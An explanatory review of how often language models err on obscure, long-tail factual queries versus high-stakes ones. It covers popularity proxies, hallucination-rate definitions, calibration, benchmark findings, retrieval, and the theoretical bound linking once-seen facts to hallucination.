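# Model Error Rates on Obscure Cases and the Oversight of Rare High-Stakes Queries

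## What makes a query obscure, and what makes it high-stakes?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, called its training data, and uses the patterns it has learned to answer questions. In that data, a few people, diseases, laws and places fill millions of pages, while most appear on a handful or on none. A query is obscure, or "long-tail", when it asks about something that rarely appears in the training data. A query is high-stakes when a wrong answer would cause serious harm. Some queries are both, but neither property implies the other.

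A question's wording does not show whether it is obscure. "Who was the director of Titanic?" and "Who was the director of The White Suit?" differ only in the title, but the second is far more obscure. Many web pages list James Cameron as the director of Titanic. Lazar Ristovski directed The White Suit, but when Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 the second question in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, it replied in a fluent sentence that the director was Sachin Kundalkar. Their test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions built this way, from 16 kinds of relationship and names that vary widely in prominence.

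### Three kinds of rarity

A subject can be rare in the training data, which is the sense that matters for obscurity. It can also be rare among the queries a particular system receives, or rare in the world, like a disease with few patients.

A subject can be rare in the world, rarely asked about or little documented without being all three. Huntington's disease affects few people but has an enormous literature. A chatbot in northern Europe may go weeks without a question about snakebite, though first-aid manuals cover it in detail. A company's internal assistant may get daily questions about an expenses policy that no public text mentions. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,917 named things from a million real chatbot conversations and found that 52% had no Wikipedia page. That is a share of distinct names, not of queries, and it excludes names for which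 the researchers found no usable web pages. Still, it suggests that little-documented subjects are a normal part of chatbot traffic, even if each one comes up only once.

Medical studies mix up these senses most often. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of model performance on rare diseases, found that prevalence correlates with training frequency and fame, and it does not claim to separate them. If accuracy falls as diseases get rarer, the cause may be a shortage of text rather than of patients. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) defines "rare" differently, as the bottom quarter of diseases by frequency in its own training corpus. The cut-off was three occurrences for one benchmark and thirty for another, so a disease with ten occurrences would be common on the first and rare on the second.

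The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) found no agreed definition of the long tail. It treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for membership, and sorts cases by language, culture, specialist domain and time. The time category can include events that were front-page news everywhere but are missing from the model because they happened after training ended.

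### Stakes

The stakes of a query are the harm an error would cause, and they depend largely on what the asker will do with the answer. "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" is a common question with a well-documented answer, but it is high-stakes because too high a figure can destroy someone's liver. A question about who performed a little-known song is obscure and close to harmless. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, used 2,157 song-and-performer questions to study overconfidence. A dosing question about a metabolic disorder with a few dozen known patients is both obscure and high-stakes.

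A query's subject area is only a crude guide to its stakes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 6,000 questions in fields such as health, law and business. One question is how many arteries cross the pelvic brim in adult men. The same wrong answer that loses a student a mark might lead a surgeon to seriously harm a patient.

It helps to write the expected harm from one type of query as a product:

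expected harm = number of queries × error rate × average harm per error

The expected harm from a type of query depends on how often it is asked, how often the model answers it wrongly, and how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is what makes it high-stakes. Obscurity affects the error rate, which tends to rise as training data thin out. Rarity in traffic lowers the expected harm, but it also means that a random sample of queries will contain few such cases. Popularity is therefore a poor substitute for a judgement about harm. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), a study of how updating one fact in a model damages others, treats popularity as a diagnostic signal rather than a measure of importance and recommends combining it with signals of domain risk.

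### Proxies for training frequency

Most developers keep their training data private, and even when the data are open, counting names across trillions of words takes a lot of compute. Researchers therefore use proxies for how often an entity appears in the data, and an entity's "popularity" means whatever the proxy measures.

Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, which are easy to fetch. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested how well page views track how often an entity appears in a model's training data. They used OLMo, a family of models whose complete training data are public, and counted mentions of 2,000 entities in its 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The rank correlation between page views and these counts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means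 no relation, averaged 0.76. Among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type it was 0.10, and for people it was practically zero.

Some of that drop occurs because correlations shrink within any narrow band; among the most-mentioned entities the figure was 0.41. The 0.76 is also weaker than it looks, because the sample contained only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. A proxy that separated these two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random would score about 0.75. So page views can separate the famous from the obscure, but on this evidence they are nearly useless for ranking obscure entities against each other. Page-view data also begin only in July 2015, and views can surge after a model's training data end, as Mozafari and colleagues note of Greenland.

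Ni and colleagues instead counted Wikipedia language links, the number of language editions with a page on the entity. This measure favours international fame, so a regional politician with thousands of articles in a single language scores one. It is also coarse at the bottom of the scale. The median song had 10 links among the song questions ChatGPT got right and 7 among those it got wrong. No Wikipedia-based count can rank the half of Zhao and colleagues' names that have no page. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links, article length and several other statistics into one score, which should reduce the effect of each statistic's quirks.

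Document counts are the most direct measure of how obscure a query is. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Matching names to entities across 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. The counts are noisy. When the researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest contained nothing useful. They also discarded every question with a count of zero as a probable matching error, so the analysis leaves out facts that are truly absent from the data. Counts from five separate text collections ranked the questions in much the same order, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97,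 so counts from an open collection can probably stand in for those from a private one.

A question about a famous subject can still be obscure, so it matters how often documents mention the subject and the answer together. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. It named Balliol, but the answer is Churchill College, Cambridge. Trinity's fame would not have shown that the question was obscure. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts of one entity alone stopped predicting accuracy when fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. Ni and colleagues found that joint mentions correlated with accuracy more strongly than either entity's popularity did.

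Even the size of the tail depends on the proxy. Sun and colleagues ranked entities by popularity and divided the list into head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. When they measured popularity by votes on the film site IMDb, 99.9% of films fell in the tail. In DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, about 83% of entities did.

### Errors, abstentions and the "hallucination rate"

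A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain by declining or replying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a widely used factual test that grades replies as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The error rate is the share of all queries that the model answers incorrectly. Coverage is the share it answers at all, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those queries. A system can also defer, passing the case to a human or another system.

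Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly rather than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. Its coverage (the share of questions it answered) was 48%, and its selective accuracy (the share of those answers that were right) was 46%. For o4-mini, the figures were 99% and 24%.

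Marking adds some error of its own. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a strict text match can mark a valid answer wrong when the answer key lacks that version of a name.

"Hallucination rate" needs more care because it has no fixed denominator. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. Its error rate is 10%. Its hallucination rate could be 10% (of all questions), 25% (of the 40 it did not answer correctly), or undefined. Besides the benchmarks above, three papers show the range: *MedMemoryBench* (2026), on the memory of healthcare assistants; *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), on getting models to abstain; and *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist.

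| Source | What the rate measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI; Sun and colleagues | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% |
| Jackson and colleagues; *MedMemoryBench* | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% |
| *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* | Answers given where the model should have abstained | Depends on which questions called for abstention |
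| *PhantomBench* | Failures to abstain on non-existent concepts | None, if every question concerns something real |

The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. Sun and colleagues measured hallucinations as a share of all questions, and GPT-4's rate fell from 23.3% on famous entities to 15.9% on obscure ones because it abstained more. As a share of the questions it answered, its errors rose from 37% to 46%. High rates are also easy to misread. Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, but that is a share of the 61% of questions it did not get right. Its error rate across all questions was about half.

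### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is any measure of how sure a model is. Stated confidence is what the model writes, such as "I am 90% sure". Probability-based confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which Ni and colleagues average. Agreement-based confidence requires asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers match in meaning.

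These measures can give different results on a single question. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Each reply was a bare date with no sign of doubt, even though all three dates were different.

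Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers that it gives at 80% confidence. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

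If a model answers 100 obscure questions with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 50 percentage points. If it also answers 900 familiar questions with 90% confidence and gets 860 right, it is right on 900 of 1,000 answers overall. Its expected calibration error (ECE) across the whole set is then zero, even though it is just as overconfident on the obscure questions. The ECE for a whole test set therefore reveals very little about obscure cases, and a separate ECE has to be computed for them.

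AUROC measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The 100 obscure answers above, all at 90%, score 0.5. If the model had given 91% to the 40 right answers and 90% to the 60 wrong ones, it would score 1.0 and still be badly overconfident. A reviewer could use those confidence levels to choose which answers to check first, but not to estimate how many are wrong.

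## How much more often do models err on obscure matters?

Language models do worse on obscure subjects than on famous ones in almost every published test, but the size of the gap varies widely, depending largely on how obscure the facts are and whether the model has to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 40% of questions about famous entities correctly and 19% of questions about obscure ones. When a later model, GPT-5.4, could choose which facts to state, it stated fewer about obscure subjects, but the share found to be accurate was hardly lower.

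### The early studies

Kandpal and colleagues grouped trivia questions by how many training documents mention both the question's subject and its answer. They tested models whose training data is public, including BLOOM. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 did.

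People who could see the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not inherently harder.

The researchers also tested whether having more relevant documents causes higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of English web text. Then they chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that originally had only a few, since both models did badly on them. Because the deletions removed about 30% of the collection, the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which could explain a small part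 of the drop.

When Mallen and colleagues tested models on PopQA, accuracy also rose strongly with page views.

Accuracy on rare questions improved slowly with model size. Among questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10^18 parameters, about six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. (Their introduction gives 10^15.) The extrapolation assumes that training data and methods stay the same, so it does not predict how later models will perform.

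Head-to-Tail, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tested 16 models on 18,171 questions, with instructions to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 40.3% on famous entities to 33.4% on the middle group and 19.0% on obscure ones. Its error rate also fell, because it abstained more often. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, accuracy fell from 16.2% to 6.1% from famous to obscure entities, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 38.6%. An earlier LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters almost never abstained, and its error rate rose from 72.8% to 88.6%. A model's error rate on obscure questions therefore depends heavily on how readily it abstains, as well as on what it has learned.

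The gap also varied by subject. GPT-4's accuracy on films fell from 59.3% to 10.9%, but its accuracy on books fell only from 22.8% to 16.9%. The rarity of the relationship asked about, such as "sister college of", had no consistent effect across models.

### What newer models have changed

Much of the difficulty that the strongest recent models have with obscure facts is in recalling them, not storing them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as "known" only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, including two that gave the answer and asked for the subject.

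GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering raised these recall rates to about 96% and 83%, cutting the gap from 21 percentage points to about 12. The researchers note that these facts are relatively prominent, so the results may not carry over to more obscure material.

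Longer answers show a gap too. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had GPT-5 describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. An automatic checker split each text into separate statements, about 25 to 30 per entity, and looked for support on the entity's Wikipedia page. It found support for 74% of statements about the most-viewed rivers and 50% of statements about the least-viewed. The figures were 88% and 63% for disasters, and 77% and 63% for cars.

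Part of that gap comes from the checking, because an obscure river's page may be too short to confirm a true statement. When the checker could also read other Wikipedia pages found by a search, the gap shrank from 24 to 13 points for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars. But most of that change came from lower scores on famous entities, perhaps because the extra text distracted the checker, so the narrower gap isn't necessarily more accurate.

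River lengths allow a check that does not depend on how much text Wikipedia has. GPT-5's average error was 10% of the true length for the most-viewed rivers, 4% for the middle group and 17% for the least-viewed. For a much smaller Llama model, the figures were 7%, 11% and 63%. The reference lengths also contain mistakes. For example, the database that supplied them listed the 156-mile Chicago River as 1.6 miles long.

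The gap looks different again when a model can choose what to say. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to list every fact they knew about an entity, or to return an empty list if they did not know the entity. It measured precision (the share of a model's statements that reference documents supported) and recall (the share of facts in those documents that the model mentioned). It measured an entity's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a public database.

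GPT-5.4's recall fell from 38.7% for the most popular entities to 24.2% for the least popular. Its precision fell only from 79.2% to 75.7%, a drop small enough to be partly chance with 1,000 statements checked per group. The precision of DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, fell further, from 63.0% to 51.2%. So for obscure entities, GPT-5.4 mostly gave less information, whereas DeepSeek's statements were also more often unsupported.

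GPT-5.4 could still make serious errors. In one example, it attributed the little-known Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference text contradicted both statements.

*LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles and checked a random sample of 1,000. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the statements and contradicted 1.2%. For subjects without one, web pages supported 57.6% and contradicted 0.6%. The share that could not be verified either way was 30.5% in the first group and 41.8% in the second. A low rate of proven falsehoods is weak evidence of accuracy on obscure subjects, because there is less text that could expose an error.

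| Source | Model | What the figure measures | Well documented | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | Correct answers | Over 55% | 25% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4 | Correct answers | 40% | 19% |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, no reasoning | Encoded facts that the model knew | 85% | 63% |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning | Encoded facts that the model knew | 96% | 83% |
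| Braslavski and colleagues | GPT-5 | Supported statements about rivers | 74% | 50% |
| Giordano and Razniewski | GPT-5.4 | Supported statements | 79% | 76% |
| Giordano and Razniewski | GPT-5.4 | Reference facts mentioned | 39% | 24% |

Each study separates famous from obscure differently, so the rows do not show a trend over time. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in the table, and later models may do better.

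### Deep in the tail

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested far more obscure material: 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, mostly about Arab culture. A language model that took no part in the test wrote an Arabic and an English question for each fact. Five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, then answered every question eight times. The researchers sorted the results by the share of valid answers that were correct:

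- **Known:** at least 75% correct, or six of eight.
- **Weak:** at least 25% but less than 75%, or two to five of eight.
- **Unknown:** less than 25%, or at most one of eight.

Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. The share was highest for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in Arabic and lowest for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in English. The models did somewhat better on English questions than on Arabic ones, even though the facts came from Arabic articles.

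A model that doesn't know a fact can abstain instead of answering incorrectly, but these models rarely did so in the runs with full error rates. Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters answered 8.5% of the Arabic questions correctly and 90.3% incorrectly, and abstained on 1.1%. On a subset of 150,001 facts, gpt-oss-120B at medium reasoning effort had an error rate of 75.9% in Arabic and 66.9% in English.

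Popularity made little difference within this set. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in Arabic, the unknown rate fell from 91% in the least popular tenth of the facts to 82% in the most popular tenth. No model's rate was below 58%, even in the most popular tenth. The effect is larger in relative terms, since the share of facts that Gemma could answer at least sometimes doubled from 9% to 18%. Page views are also a poor way to rank obscure entities against each other, and a much-viewed article can contain details that appear almost nowhere else, so the weak effect here does not contradict the large gaps between famous and obscure entities in other studies.

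**Model size.** The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma recalled 12.9% of the facts in Arabic and 17.0% in English, compared with 6.5% and 10.0% for the 12-billion version. The smaller version also missed 98% of the facts that the larger one missed.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) covered a wider range of model sizes. It tested models on long-tail facts with several documented accounts, and checked whether a model could give all of them. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave every account for 5.5% of facts on average, while the best model with more than a trillion did so for 52.4%. This compares an average with a single best result, but it suggests that much larger models do learn a good deal more long-tail facts.

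Reasoning before answering helped only slightly in the Arabic Wikipedia test. It raised the share of facts that the smaller Gemma model knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Aijaz and colleagues also varied how long gpt-oss-120B reasoned. Going from low to high effort increased the average length of its reasoning from 73 tokens to 1,420, but raised the share of known facts in Arabic only from 11.5% to 16.1%. Most of that gain came at medium effort. In English, high effort did slightly worse than medium. These gains may be overstated, because about 16% of the high-effort results dropped out, mainly when the model reached its length limit before answering.

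Two of the three reasoning models used about twice as many tokens on unknown facts as on known ones. At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens used on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This is partly true by definition, since a fact counts as unknown only if nearly all the answers are wrong.

These results seem to conflict with the large gains from reasoning that Calderon and colleagues found, but their study offers an explanation. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those it had not encoded. Reasoning should therefore help much less when a model has stored few of the facts.

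It is unclear whether the open models had stored the Arabic facts. Aijaz and colleagues argue that they had not, because the models failed all eight attempts at 91–98% of the unknown facts, and because a probe could distinguish known from unknown facts before the model answered. But they did not show the models the text around each fact, a method Calderon and colleagues used to elicit facts that ordinary questions missed. Eight wrong answers could mean that the model never stored the fact or that it could not retrieve it, and someone who asks a plain question gets a wrong answer in both cases.

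Different model families failed on many of the same facts. Jaccard similarity across families (the number of facts in both of two sets divided by the number in either) was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for known ones.

Much of the overlap in unknown facts would occur by chance. If two models each fail on a random 90% of facts, both will fail on 81% and at least one will fail on 99%, which gives a similarity of 81/99, or 0.82. The measured overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce. In Arabic, the sets of known facts overlapped less than the sets of unknown facts, but their overlap was 5 to 12 times what chance would produce.

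A fact unknown to one model was also unknown to a model from another family 76–99% of the time, which is 4 to 22 percentage points above the second model's overall unknown rate. A second model is therefore unlikely to correctly answer an obscure question that the first one got wrong. However, the two may give different wrong answers, and that disagreement could be a warning.

### Less prominent courts and cases

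Models show a similar pattern on legal questions. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh, Suzgun and Ho, 2024) asked models checkable questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as which court decided a case and whether it affirmed the lower court's ruling. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, according to a summary in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025).

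Another review, *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), reports that the models in the study did poorly on localised legal knowledge, such as cases from the district courts, the lowest level of the federal system. They made fewer errors about more prominent cases. The review links regional differences to the national importance of certain appeal courts, including those covering New York and California.

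The models in that study are now old, and later work has measured something slightly different, which is how often models hallucinate citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) examined the citations that successive ChatGPT models produced in legal documents. About 25% of citations from GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose again in newer models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o release.

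The models also differed in which cases they cited. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations each, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. The fall from 25% to 1.23% is more impressive because the newer model was citing less familiar cases. The later rise is harder to interpret, since newer models may have become less reliable on any given case or may be citing more obscure ones. Only a comparison of equally prominent cases could distinguish between these explanations.

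*Place Matters* (2025) compared answers to legal questions about three fairly populous English-speaking places and warns that a model's performance in one jurisdiction may not carry over to another. It suggests that error rates may be even higher in small jurisdictions, where fewer websites discuss the law, but it did not test any.

A case's prominence does not indicate how much harm an error about it could do. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing authorities that do not exist or do not support their argument, but a lawyer can also lose a lawsuit by misstating a landmark ruling.

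### Ambiguous names, strict grading and question format

Some of the measured gap comes from flaws in the tests. Obscure entities often share their names with others; English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers. A test question may be about one of them without specifying which. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found in *LongTailQA* that 8–30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar tests are about entities whose names are not unique. Adding the missing details improved models' accuracy by up to 24.7%.

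That is a substantial effect, but it is probably too small to explain the whole gap. If 30% of the obscure questions in Head-to-Tail had been impossible for GPT-4 because of ambiguous names, removing them would raise its accuracy on obscure entities from 19% to about 27%, still well short of the 40% it achieved on famous ones. The benchmark's questions already included details such as a book's publication year, though these did not always help. When Sun and colleagues asked who wrote *Choke*, "published in 1996", GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods.

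Strict grading can also make models look worse than they are. In a pilot by Aijaz and colleagues, a model appeared to know 6 of 200 facts when asked in English. Once the grader accepted alternative names and spellings, the count rose to 30. The full study used those alternatives, but its grader still tended to reject answers that a second model judged correct. The two graders disagreed on 4.6–13.4% of answers, depending on the model tested. The share of facts the models don't know is therefore probably somewhat lower than the reported 67–93%, though still high.

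The format of a prompt affects the error rate on both famous and obscure subjects. Sun and colleagues normally showed ChatGPT two worked examples, one of which ended in "unsure". When they replaced the other with an example of the same type as the test question, ChatGPT attempted more answers. On obscure entities its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, but its error rate nearly doubled, from 10.5% to 20.2%. Accuracy on famous entities also rose, from 29.4% to 38.3%, so the accuracy gap between famous and obscure entities remained. A model's measured error rate on obscure questions therefore holds only for the particular prompt used.

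The direction of a question also affects accuracy. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when Calderon and colleagues asked about them in the order of the original text, and 74% when they asked in reverse. The disadvantage disappeared when the model chose from a list of answers. Rewording a question without changing its direction had no significant effect.

Other choices in these studies hide part of the gap. Braslavski and colleagues left out very short Wikipedia articles. Giordano and Razniewski required at least 2,000 characters of article text and ten Wikidata statements. These rules make grading more reliable but exclude the most obscure subjects.

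### How far retrieval closes the gap

Retrieval means finding relevant text and adding it to the prompt before the model answers. With the right text, obscurity makes little difference to accuracy. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare questions. The models even did slightly better on questions with fewer relevant training documents, as people had.

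A real system has to find that paragraph first, so the researchers next used a standard keyword search to pick three paragraphs from Wikipedia. This improved accuracy at every level of obscurity, again most on rare questions. But the search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph when a fact was rare.

Aijaz and colleagues simulated what perfect retrieval could achieve. The smaller Gemma model answered from memory when it had the fact and looked up everything else. Its accuracy on the Arabic questions rose from 8.5% to 87.3%, and its error rate fell from 90.3% to 1.6%. No real system could count on these gains, because the simulation assumed that every search found the right sentence and used the answer key to decide when the model could rely on its memory.

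Real searches also return irrelevant or misleading text. Xion and colleagues found that retrieving more documents did not by itself improve accuracy, although models did very well when they received exactly the right information. Clearing up ambiguous names helped systems with retrieval much more than models working from memory, presumably because a search for a shared name can return pages about the wrong person or place.

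*Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated on 17–33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. In a separate study, general-purpose models without such tools hallucinated on at least 58% of queries. The studies used different queries, so the comparison is rough, and the figures do not isolate obscure cases.

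Retrieval cannot help with subjects that have no usable sources. Web search can cover subjects that have no Wikipedia page, but *LLMpedia* found usable web evidence for only 311 of the 433 such subjects in its sample. For the other 28%, a model with web search would have had little more than its own memory to rely on.

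## Why do models answer when they have not learned the fact?

A model that has not learned a person's birthday will often give a date instead of replying that it does not know. One reason is that in the first stage of training, a model learns to continue text as people write it, and people who write about birthdays usually state them. Another reason is that most tests give no credit for abstaining, so developers who aim for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

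### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them state a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. If we delete one of the 10,000 at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 9,999 lack that birthday. So the next birthday statement from the same source, perhaps in a new obituary, also has roughly a 20% chance of stating a birthday that the text lacks.

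The Good-Turing estimate takes the share of statements whose content appears exactly once as the chance that the next statement will be new. Statisticians call that chance the missing mass. The estimate is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

Let p be the probability that any one statement gives a particular birthday. The chance that the first n statements omit this birthday and the next one gives it is p(1 − p)^n. The birthday's expected contribution to the share of one-offs is p(1 − p)^(n−1). The sums of these two quantities over all birthdays differ by at most 1/n, which is 0.01 percentage points here. Chance variation in the sample adds a larger error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

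The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 8,000 statements cover 1,000 people, two-thirds of the people in the text appear just once.

### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to work out a minimum rate at which a base model must state falsehoods. In their setting nobody asks a question, and the model simply produces statements. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no pattern in the text would let a reader infer the missing ones. Their main example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. For birthdays, the argument runs as follows:

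1. About 20% of the source's birthday statements give a birthday that is absent from the training text.
2. A calibrated base model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as the source does, so about 20% of its own statements will be unseen ones.
3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

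Here, a model is "calibrated" if, for all the statements it produces with a given probability, the source produces them with that same probability on average. This differs from the usual meaning, which is that a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Training tends to give base models this kind of calibration. If a model gave a group of statements too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability up or down would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that, for the group their proof uses, the size of this mismatch equals the slope of the training loss under such scaling. Training that reaches a minimum of the loss should therefore leave little mismatch.

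Kalai and Vempala's theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure that one is willing to accept:

falsehood rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

- M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training statements, n. In the example it is 20%.
- Miscalibration measures how far the model is from perfect calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1.
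- The third term allows for lucky guesses. The quantity e^(−s) is the ratio of true statements to false ones, which for birthdays is 1/364.
- The last term is the sampling error of the Good-Turing estimate.

The theorem assumes that every training statement is true, that each document contains at most one fact, and that the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes. These conditions were chosen to favor the model, to show that it would state falsehoods even after training on perfect text. The strongest assumption, called regularity, is that given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and the source is expected to produce them equally often. A looser version allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely as the average, and multiplies the third term by r.

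### What the bound guarantees for the birthdays

With only 10,000 statements, the guaranteed rate is well below 20%, and at high confidence there is no guarantee at all. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that suits birthdays better, because it includes questions and lets the model reply "I don't know". It holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ M − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

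Here N is the number of training examples, and W is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays). The table applies both versions to a perfectly calibrated model when M is 20%.

| Version | Statements | Confidence | Lucky guesses | Sampling error | Guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | 10,000 | 90% | 8 points | 5 points | 7% |
| Kalai and Vempala | 10,000 | 99% | 82 points | 6 points | None |
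| Kalai and colleagues | 10,000 | 99% | 0.5 points | 90 points | None |
| Kalai and colleagues | 100 million | 99% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18% |

The figures in the first two rows are slightly generous because they are calculated as if birthdays were perfectly regular, although a person with one known birthday cannot have another. The often-repeated claim that a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear only once is therefore a good approximation for a very large text but not for a small one.

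The rate is also an average over questions, weighted by how often the source discusses each person. A model may almost never get Einstein's birthday wrong, but if it picks a date for someone absent from the training text, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. People who mostly ask about obscure subjects would therefore see a much higher error rate than average.

### Which errors the bound explains

The bound explains errors about facts that tend to appear only once in the training text, such as details in obituaries or the minutes of town meetings. It gives no reason to expect errors about national capitals, which appear many times, and models rarely get those wrong. It also does not cover arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule that applies to problems it has never seen.

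The bound also does not explain invented references to books and articles. Authors, publishers and indexes all list the same publication, so most publications should appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause instead. The bound does not explain why BLOOM did so badly on facts mentioned in about ten documents either, since those facts were rare but appeared more than once.

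More training text does not necessarily reduce the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

No general proof could raise the bound much above M. Kalai and Vempala show this by constructing a nearly calibrated model that states falsehoods at a rate of M or less. It repeats a memorised fact with probability 1 − M and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. The model is impractical, but it meets all the theorem's conditions.

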